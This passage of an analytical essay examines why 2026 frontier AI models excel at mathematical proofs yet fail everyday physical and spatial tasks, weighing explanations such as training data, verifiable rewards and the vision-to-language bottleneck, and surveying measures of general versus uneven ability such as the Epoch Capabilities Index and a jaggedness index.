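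When instructions asked for the missing information, people wrote captions with more counts and spatial relations, and models trained further on such captions improved. This is the best evidence for the data explanation, because the researchers changed the data and the skill changed with it. The evidence comes from open models, most of them much less capable than frontier models.

Earlier work on colour suggests that larger language models can sometimes learn facts that people rarely state. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more frequent than "yellow banana", because writers seldom mention a colour that readers already expect. RoBERTa, a small language model, accordingly ranked green as the most likely colour of bananas. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models on objects with one typical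 colour. Choosing the colour that appears most often beside the object's name in books gives the right answer 44% of the time. The largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM, shown five examples first, were right 82% and 81% of the time.

Those models were trained without images, so they must have inferred the banana's colour from text, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer passages may state it outright. Colour is also an easier case than position, because nearly every banana is yellow but a cat may be on either side of a dog. If the data explanation is right, adding the unsaid facts to the training data should repair a particular skill without changing the model's size, structure or rewards.

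### A model that solves only the hard puzzles

An experiment with a sliding puzzle isolates the effect of training data. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order.

Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a sequence of symbols. The first 16 symbols give the starting board, each later symbol names the tile that moves next, and a full stop marks the end. There are 17 distinct symbols: the 15 tiles, the gap and the full stop. A conventional program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in those solutions. It had no other training and was not given the rules.

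The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, all but two with exactly the moves the conventional program would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has 16!/2 possible boards, about 10.5 trillion.

Next, Bhatia gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that had no room to move. Given a board that was already solved, it failed in the same way instead of stopping. It had assigned its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

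Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so in a million training boards the expected number is

1,000,000 / 3,000,000 ≈ 0.33,

and there was probably not a single one. Yet every solution in the training data passed through a board one move from the end, and the model had learned to make that last move. It had only ever done so after a long series of other moves, and never from an easy board at the start.

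Three of the four explanations do not apply to this result, because easy and hard boards do not differ in evolutionary age, the model received no rewards, and there were no pictures to convert. Imitating a lopsided set of examples was enough to make the model excellent at hard puzzles and very bad at trivial ones. Frontier models may still fail for other reasons, because they learn from far more varied material and are then trained further through practice. Easy boards are also rare in the data for mathematical reasons, whereas everyday physics is rare in text because people take it for granted.

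The puzzle would also be a good way to test remedies. The data explanation predicts that adding some short solutions to the training set would fix the problem, and that rewarding the model for solving more random boards would help much less, because random boards are almost never easy.

### What a computer can check

Imitation alone is a poor explanation for the proofs of 2026, since nobody had written them down for a model to copy. After learning from text, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that this works well when a model can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and have a computer score each one.

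Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions, since a program like Lean can check a proof and tests can check code. Karpathy expects such tasks to improve quickly, perhaps beyond the best experts. Tasks that combine common sense with knowledge of a real situation should lag, because models can only improve at them by imitation or by carrying over skills from other tasks. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* makes a similar point about law, where a model can't write millions of arguments and learn immediately which ones are good.

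Karpathy has since added that developers must also care about the task. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, gives the example of chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. He attributes this to someone at OpenAI having added a large amount of chess data to the training set. In a post from April that Willison (2026) quotes, he gives two reasons for the progress in coding: tests provide a clear reward, and business customers value the result, so most of the effort goes there. The summary of his talk, which he had a language model write, puts the idea as a rough formula:

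spike in ability ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value.

Nobody can measure most of these terms, but the formula is still useful because it shows how a task can be neglected when a single factor is close to zero. For example, a computer could easily check the answer to the car wash question, but there was little money in training a model to get it right.

The addition also makes the explanation harder to refute, because anyone can say after a failure that the developers had not tried. A computer can also check the answers to many physical tasks. For example, a simulator can determine whether a tower fell or a route went through a wall. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers to BabyVision-style puzzles, it improved only slightly overall and got worse at mazes. Rewards strengthen methods that sometimes succeed, so they can do little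 for a model that has no such method.

If reward is the main cause, a physical skill should improve sharply once developers train models on it in simulation, even if the written material about it stays the same. Related but untrained skills should improve less.

### Turning pictures into something like words

A multimodal model can lose visual information before it begins to reason, a problem called the language bottleneck. Typically, one component converts the picture into a limited series of units, which the language model processes together with the units that stand for words. If the conversion loses the exact curve of an edge or the distance between two cars, neither practice nor later reasoning can recover it.

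*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way models can lose visual detail. Components trained on simple captions learn to extract what captions mention and neglect the rest. Models also tend to rely more on text than on images, which leads to answers that sound plausible but have little to do with the picture.

Such a loss would matter for jigsaw puzzles, because the outline of a piece is hard to describe in words. The screenwriter John August tested several models on jigsaws over a few days, and in *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles* (2026) he compares them to Olympic athletes who can't tie their own shoes. His tests were informal, and a lack of training on jigsaws would explain the failure equally well.

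Better evidence comes from experiments that give the model the exact information in another way. Berman and colleagues' simulated robot arm succeeded far more often once the model could get an object's exact distance. GPT-6 Astra also had exact information when it achieved near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, because it received the screens as text with no loss of detail. The harness it used also preserved its reasoning.

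However, the bottleneck is hard to separate from the data explanation. If the visual component discards depth because captions never mention it, better captions might fix the problem. The units are also lists of numbers rather than words, so they could in principle record a distance precisely. If the conversion itself causes the failure, a model that fails with a picture should succeed when given the same scene as a list of measurements.

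### Intuitive physics learned from video

Meta's V-JEPA learns from video, without language. One network converts a video into a representation, a list of numbers that captures its content. A second network receives the representation of the same video with large blocks hidden, and predicts the representation of the missing parts. Because it doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable detail and capture things like where an object will be next.

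The 98% that Garrido and colleagues reported for V-JEPA was its best result. On two other sets of video pairs, each pairing a possible event with an impossible one, it scored 66% and 62%, where guessing would score 50%. A model that predicts pixels did barely better than an untrained network, which suggests that training on video is not enough and that what the model is trained to predict also matters. But V-JEPA and the pixel model were trained on different videos, which may explain some of the difference.

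After training on only 128 hours of video, V-JEPA scored over 70% on the benchmark where the full version scored 98%. The result is somewhat less impressive because Garrido and colleagues kept the total amount of training equivalent to 30 years of video, so the model went through the same 128 hours about 2,000 times. The choice of video mattered more than the amount. Tutorials, such as cooking videos, worked best, while clips of simple motions, such as throwing something, left the model close to chance.

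V-JEPA's physical sense is also narrow. It is good at detecting that an object has vanished or changed shape, but close to chance when the impossible event involves two objects, such as a collision or one object passing through another. It processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, and it can't take an action into account when predicting what will happen. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to handle objects to learn about them.

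Others think that handling objects is essential. The Yale Review argues that people learn by intervening in the world, which a language model without a body can't do. It quotes Yann LeCun, one of V-JEPA's creators, and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence". *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system could in theory learn physical intuition without a body but would learn it much more easily with one. V-JEPA learned without a body that objects persist, but it has trouble with collisions, so it remains unclear whether other kinds of physical knowledge require a body.

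These results count against a strong reading of Moravec's paradox. One version of V-JEPA with 115 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, scored over 85%, so at least one evolutionarily old skill is not especially hard to compute. The results fit the data explanation well, since training on the right videos produced the skill. They also fit the bottleneck explanation, because much larger models did poorly on the same videos. But those models had to answer in words, and they are now several generations old.

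### What the gains of 2026 favour

Models improved quickly at physical tasks in the summer and autumn of 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, doubled Sol's score on the physical and spatial questions of Humanity's Sixth Sense and did far better on ARC-AGI-3's games. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra doubled GPT-6 Astra's success rate on Ember-0's robot tasks.

Moravec's paradox fits the order of events, since models were proving famous theorems while they still struggled with laundry. But it doesn't explain the speed of progress, because how long ago a skill evolved gives no reason to expect machines to double their success at it in two months. The paradox may be more useful for explaining why people find the contrast between theorems and laundry so strange. Erdil's version holds up better because he predicted which jobs would be automated first and gave no dates.

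The reward explanation best fits games and proofs, which a model can attempt repeatedly and a computer can score automatically. If developers now train models in simulators, it also fits the uneven progress in robotics, because simulators handle rigid objects such as piano keys much more easily than cloth. It fits the improvement on street photographs less well, because a person had to write the reference answer to each question, and a computer can't produce millions of such answers from ordinary photographs.

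GPT-6 Astra matched people on two-dimensional spatial tests, which is a problem for the data explanation because Kamath and colleagues did not expect spatial reasoning to emerge from scale. Developers may have added the kind of data they recommend, and if so, the result supports them. Outsiders don't know enough about the training data to tell whether this happened.

In RoboColiseum, general-purpose models beat specialised robot programs at understanding space. The strongest version of the bottleneck, in which models that reason in language can't handle space at all, therefore now looks wrong. A weaker version still fits the remaining errors, many of which involve depth and exact position. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had trouble fitting a puzzle piece into its slot.

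The breadth of the improvement is harder to explain, because GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at games, photographs and visual puzzles in one release. If each skill depends on its own data and rewards, OpenAI must have worked on all of them separately. Alternatively, practice at some tasks may have carried over to others, but Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in autumn 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Only OpenAI has the training records needed to tell which happened.

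## How to measure whether abilities are general or uneven

Whether GPT-6 Astra's broad improvement reflects one general ability or many separate gains depends partly on what "general" means. Researchers use the word in at least four senses, which require different measurements.

### Four senses of "general"

In the everyday sense, a system is general if it can do most of what people can do. Researchers measure this by listing tasks, setting a standard for each and checking which standards the system meets. One serious weakness counts against generality in this sense, however good the system is at everything else.

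Psychologists use "general intelligence" for a pattern in test scores. People who do better than others on one mental test tend to do better on the rest, so one number, called the general factor or g, accounts for a good part of the differences in every score. Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904. It concerns how test-takers differ from one another, not how high they score. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) notes that researchers have found the pattern in orangutans, dogs and deer. Dogs show it even though they can't do most human tasks.

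Generality can also mean transfer, where practising one skill improves another that the system hasn't practised. Test scores alone can't establish transfer, because they don't record which skills the system practised.

Chollet proposed a fourth sense in 2019. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises his argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data without giving a system any general power of reasoning. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. His measure accounts for the system's initial knowledge, the amount of experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If one chess player needs a thousand games to reach a certain level and another needs ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first learned more efficiently.

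A model could do well in many areas without transferring skills between them if its developers trained every skill separately. It could also learn quickly but know too little to be broadly competent.

### How to extract a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Tests differ in difficulty, so they standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then calculate the correlation r between each pair of tests, which is 1 if every model has the same standardised score on both tests and 0 if the scores have no linear relationship. If all the correlations are positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

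Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model:

G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K,

where z₁ to z_K are a model's standardised scores on the K tests, and the squares of the weights add up to one. G is the model's general score. If one factor dominates, G accounts for a large share of all the variation in the table. When every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, that share is

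(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If every pair of five tests has a correlation of 0.71, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5, or about 77%, of the total variance in scores. It would still explain 20% if the five tests were unrelated. Factor analysis, a related method, sets aside the variation peculiar to each test and usually gives a lower figure, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

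### What researchers have found in language models

The 2024 published version of Ilić and Gignac's study covers 591 models and 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. In people, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

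Part of the difference comes from the tests. Many had hundreds or thousands of questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, so luck had little effect on the scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also similar in kind, and none measured spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac used the term "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence", leaving open whether it reflects intelligence or accumulated achievement. The general factor they found is real, but these tests can't show whether it includes physical reasoning.

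*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes a similar analysis of 156 newer models on ten benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper is more critical of the benchmarks, concluding that many of them seem to measure the same thing.

Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 29 models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023): comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes conflicts between such findings to the choice of tests and models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Correlated factors can themselves share a general factor, so finding three factors doesn't rule out a general one.

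Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* includes tests closer to everyday physics. The first component in its analysis accounts for about half of the variation in scores. SimpleBench, which asks everyday questions in words, has a weight of 0.27 on this component, close to the 0.30 of GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. When models improve at expert science, they therefore tend to improve at everyday questions too. The Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT), in which a model looks at a drawing of ramps and predicts where a ball will land, is not among the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights. Physical prediction from pictures therefore seems to follow the first component less closely.

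All of these studies have to account for progress over time. Newer models are better at nearly everything, which is enough to make any two tests correlate, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Krakauer had complete scores on five tests for 19 models, and one component explained 90% of the variation. It still explained 77% after he subtracted each test's upward trend over time, so the component reflects more than progress.

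Krakauer also suspects that the factor is splitting. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. But the later group has only four models, whose standardised scores can vary in at most three independent directions. The largest component must therefore account for at least a third of the variation, and it would often account for more than half even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the group is too small to confirm a split.

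A strong factor would be compatible with Chollet's view that AI has many separate skills, so it would not prove that models have a single general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests can correlate because each one draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them. Language models also share much of their training text and basic design.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

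The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the common factor into a scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A program estimates all three from the published scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score about 72% on them, and a model with a capability of 140 about 25%.

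Epoch AI rates models on an arbitrary scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and rates every other model relative to them. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating, because scores near the top or bottom of a test are weak evidence of how good the model is.

Epoch AI justifies a single scale partly by how well the benchmarks agree. In its *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models is 0.79 when the benchmarks are of the same type and 0.68 when they are of different types. Epoch AI warns that some correlations rest on as few as five shared models and that benchmarks covering many years will agree more. This is because almost any test would rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025.

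The ranking of the best models depends on which benchmarks go into the index. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. When Epoch AI calculates the index from mathematics benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scores 170. On software benchmarks alone, it scores 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

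The four points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also look small beside the improvement on the physical and spatial questions of Humanity's Sixth Sense, from 26.3% to 53.6%. For the formula to produce such a rise from four points, the benchmark would need a slope of

[ln(0.536/0.464) − ln(0.263/0.737)] / 4 ≈ 0.29,

steeper than that of ARC-AGI. Some benchmarks may be that steep, and both ratings have some uncertainty. But the model may equally have improved more at these questions than in general, which a single index cannot express.

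The ECI does not include human performance, so it rates a task as difficult if language models do badly at it, even if any child could do it. A model with a high ECI may also fall short of a human standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard expected of an employee.

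### How models can share a factor and still trail people

A small invented table shows why a common factor among models is compatible with a large gap between models and people:

| | Exams | Physical puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 80 | 40 |
| Model C | 95 | 55 |
| People | 70 | 95 |

Each model scores exactly 40 points lower on puzzles than on exams. Exam and puzzle scores therefore correlate perfectly across the three models, and one factor accounts for all the variation in them. Yet even Model C, which scores 25 points above people on exams, scores 40 points below them on puzzles. The correlation depends only on how the models differ from one another, so subtracting the same amount from all their puzzle scores doesn't change it.

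Including people as a fourth test-taker lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.18. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had the same problem with real data when it added human groups to the ECI in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and VPCT but near chance on graduate-level science, while many models do the opposite. No single scale could fit both patterns, so the lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that are easy for people.

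They then fitted four scales to the full set of benchmarks. The best models scored above every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning. Human experts still scored above the best models on fluid intelligence, which covers the abstract puzzles and VPCT. On this scale, the best models came out above the average person in six of the ten runs of the analysis and below in four.

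The researchers had scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Different runs produced different scales until the researchers added assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. The results are good evidence that one scale is too few to describe models and people together, but much weaker evidence that four is the right number.

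### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues built the comparison with people into their measure. For each task they calculate a z-score, which is the number of human standard deviations between the model and the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the model's score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of human scores. They then clip z, which means that any value above a limit C counts as C and any value below −C counts as −C. They suggest C = 3. This prevents one enormous advantage, such as a calculator's at multiplication, from swamping everything else. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

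J = √[ (1/N) · Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ],

where N is the number of tasks, z′ᵢ is the clipped score on task i and z̄′ is the average of the clipped scores. If a model is equally far above or below people at every task, J is zero.

The worked example uses two tasks. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American school mathematics competition on which humans averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles on which humans averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

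| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Mathematics z-score | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 41% | 75% |
| Visual puzzle z-score | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is (1.99 + 1.02)/2 ≈ 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both tasks but much more at the visual puzzles, so its two scores moved closer together and the index fell. The weaker score also rose from below the human average to above it. That rise matters more for breadth than the fall in the index, since a model equally bad at everything would have an index of zero.

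Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method, but the example also shows how much the index depends on choices made beforehand.

A model's abilities look more even when the profile includes many similar tests of its strong subject. Suppose the profile contained nine mathematics tests and one puzzle test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on each of the nine. Its index would fall from 1.50 to about 0.90, as low as Gemini 3 Pro's.

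The human baselines also differ. In mathematics, Morris and colleagues compare the models with experts, represented by students who qualified for the competition, but in visual puzzles they compare them with ordinary people. Most adults would do far worse than those students. If the models were compared with ordinary adults in mathematics too, and both reached the limit of 3, the indices would be about 2.01 and 1.26. Gemini 3 Pro would still be the smoother model, but both would look much more jagged.

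Clipping can make a weak model look less jagged than it is. In the invented table above, suppose that human scores have a standard deviation of 20 on both tests. Without clipping, all three models have an index of about 1.63, because each is 40 points lower on puzzles than on exams. With a limit of 3, Model A's puzzle score of −3.75 counts as −3 and its index falls to 1.25, so the worst model appears to be the least jagged.

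Each test also has a maximum z-score. A perfect score gives (15 − 6.24)/3.5 ≈ 2.50 on AIME 2025 but only 1.57 on the visual puzzles. A model that answered everything correctly would therefore have an index of about 0.47, entirely because the tests have different maximums. Easy tests cannot show how far a model exceeds people, so the index measures weaknesses better than superhuman strengths.

### Scoring a model against human abilities

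Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set out to measure breadth more completely. By their definition, an AI has artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis of human tests. Each of ten abilities is worth up to ten points:

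| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. These separate scores are far more informative than the total of 57%, and they fit the contrast between expert answers and visual mistakes. But the scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger in several of these areas.

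Physical reasoning counts for little in the scheme and is split across categories. A question about what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete tests common sense, which is worth two of the hundred points, and GPT-4 already had both. Spatial reasoning from pictures is part of visual processing. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill because they want to measure the mind rather than the body, so folding laundry does not count.

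The equal weights and the human categories are choices rather than findings. Ilić and Gignac expected their tests to fall into four groups from the same theory, but apart from the general factor they found only one, which combined knowledge with reading. Models may lack some of the divisions between abilities that people have, and may have others that people lack. Other definitions use different tasks. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI by the ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's results on games leave open whether it meets that standard.

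Adding up the points also lets strengths compensate for weaknesses. A model that was perfect at everything else but blind would score 90%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system which fails completely at an essential ability should not count as nearly general. He replaces the ordinary average of the scores s₁ to s_n with a generalised one:

M_p = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n ]^(1/p).

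When p is 1, M_p is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. At p = 0, M_p is the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure, compared with 58% on the ordinary average as he calculates it, and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with 27%.

The objection is reasonable, but the 24% figure depends heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero in memory storage, and one zero makes a geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of 0.000001. With that floor and the scores in the table, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15%. With a floor of 0.01, it would be about 39%. No test can distinguish a memory ability of one in a million from one in a hundred, yet using the larger floor more than doubles the result. Reporting the lowest score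 next to the average would make the same point without a floor.

### Measuring transfer and learning

None of these measures can establish transfer, because benchmark scores would look much the same in two possible worlds that Epoch AI describes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, every skill needs separate work, but developers fund that work for many skills because customers want them.

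The second component in Epoch AI's analysis slightly favours the contingent world. It separates models that are good at long computer tasks, nearly all of them versions of Claude, from models that are good at advanced mathematics and vision, including VPCT. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. However, the component was only borderline significant, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. By May 2026 the newest Claude models' mathematics scores were within a point of their overall ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). Anthropic may have trained them on more mathematics, or training in other areas may have improved their mathematics.

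An experiment could decide such cases by training a model on one skill and testing it on others, with everything else held fixed. Outsiders can't do this with frontier models. Epoch AI suggests testing these models on unusual tasks that weren't in their training data, then checking whether the results follow the general factor. But the training data are secret, so nobody outside the companies knows which tasks would qualify.

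The same secrecy makes it hard to apply Chollet's definition. The move counts in ARC-AGI-3 come close to it, but they depend on the harness and measure only how efficiently a model learns during the test. To calculate efficiency as Chollet defined it, researchers would also need to know how many similar games were in the model's training data. Human players may also have relevant experience from other video games, but researchers can ask them about it.

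## Does the gap show that AI ability is patchy?

People who conclude from the gap between theorems and failed puzzles that AI ability is patchy usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Frontier models perform at expert level in several fields.
2. The same models fail physical tasks that children can do.
3. Anything with a general ability that managed the harder tasks would also manage the easier ones.
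4. So the ability of frontier models is not general.

The conclusion follows only if "harder" means harder for the model as well as for people, and "fail" means that the model lacks the ability, not just that it got the answer wrong. Most objections concern one of these two conditions.

### Do the same models succeed and fail?

In mathematics, expert performance is beyond reasonable doubt, because a program can check a proof of an open problem. In other fields, a model can give the right answer for a bad reason. In her Yale Review essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a neural network from 2018 that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training images. Rulers would not have helped it in a clinic that photographed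 every lesion with one, or none.

The evidence from late 2026 supports the claim that frontier models fail physical tasks most people find easy, but not quite the stronger claim that the same models fail children's tasks. Many of the documented failures come from models of 2024 and 2025, while the famous proofs come from models of 2026. The clearest case of both in one system is GPT-6 Astra, which solved almost all of the hardest section of FrontierMath but trailed people by 41 points on the physical and spatial questions of Humanity's Sixth Sense. That comparison did not include children, unlike BabyVision and the Animal-AI study, which tested models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

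Even that claim needs rechecking with each model release. In April 2026, Metz reported that the leading systems had failed to master any of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Less than five months later, GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score, though only with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a more recent gain in robotics. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated test that Anthropic ran itself, scores rose from 27.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 64.9% for its successor.

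Some test makers also choose questions because models get them wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 equally easy questions and misses 50. A researcher who keeps only those 50 has a test on which the model scored zero. On a retest, the model will score about 95% if its errors were random slips, but close to zero again if they came from a lasting weakness. Retesting a model on selected failures can therefore show that a weakness exists, but not how common it is.

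Humanity's First Exam selected questions that models failed and then repeated them, and the best models got 96% to 98% right. Humanity's Sixth Sense did not select its questions this way, so its much lower scores are better evidence of a gap. With these corrections, the claim holds best for judging depth and reach in real scenes and for using a robot to handle things like cloth and dishes, but it no longer holds for most everyday questions asked in words.

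### Whose scale of difficulty?

People who can do hard tasks can usually do easy ones too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued that we cannot assume the same of machines, as Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* notes.

People tend to make the inference anyway. In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied how people expect AI to perform on standardised mathematics questions. Participants took a failure on an easy question as a sign of low ability, and a success on a hard one as a sign that the AI would get easier ones right. But the AI's results were unrelated to how hard people found the questions. This habit may explain much of the appeal of the claim that an AI with general ability could do the easier tasks.

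The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, shows something similar in paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that AI's success rate does not fall on projects that take professionals longer, and may even rise slightly. It would be expected to fall if the same things were hard for AI and for people. The models tested still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art work that would take a person hours.

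Tasks could also be ranked by how hard machines find them. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers would then count as easy, and an adult who couldn't do it mentally would have failed an easy task. If such failures show that an ability isn't general, then human ability isn't general either. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to accept that a general ability can have gaps, or explain why tasks should be ranked by how hard humans find them.

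Judging AI by what humans find easy is useful in practice because people want AI to work in homes, streets and offices, where tasks constantly require ordinary physical sense and rarely require multiplying twenty-digit numbers. This makes failures of physical reasoning important, but it doesn't make the failed tasks easier for every kind of mind.

Success at a hard task is a better reason to expect success at an easy one when the hard task includes the easy one. Someone who can plan a route through a building must be able to tell where its walls are. But proving a theorem doesn't involve judging where a stop sign stands, so we can't infer one ability from the other. Even when one task includes the other, the inference can fail. Bhatia's small model solved scrambled sliding puzzles by passing through a board one move from the end, yet failed when it started from such a board.

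Critics can also overrate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. In fact, more than a quarter of the people who answered the car wash question chose to walk, and many students draw a curved path for a ball that should go straight. But overrating people can't explain the gap on Humanity's Sixth Sense, because people took the same test and did far better than the models.

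### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows (its competence) from what it does on a given occasion (its performance). For example, an English speaker who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who study babies and animals use it routinely, while those who compare people with machines mostly neglect it.

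Looking-time studies suggest that babies expect unsupported things to fall, so when they drop their favourite toys, it is probably because they have poor control of their hands. Fairer tests can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds, so researchers raised one, named Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

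Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or choosing different tasks that suit each. In one experiment, he and a colleague gave people a machine's limits. Image-recognition networks that had to pick a label from a fixed list had confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the machines more often than chance, so at least some of the bizarre answers came from the forced choice rather than from a difference in how networks and people see.

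Some of the physical tests meet Firestone's standard, and their results are mixed. In Butter-Bench, people driving the same robot still did far better than the models, but in ARC-AGI-3 the gap closed once the software let GPT-6 Astra keep its own reasoning.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Critics often point out that a model can succeed without competence, for example by memorising the answer. Millière and Rathkopf argue that critics should be equally cautious about failures, and they describe three reasons why a competent model might fail.

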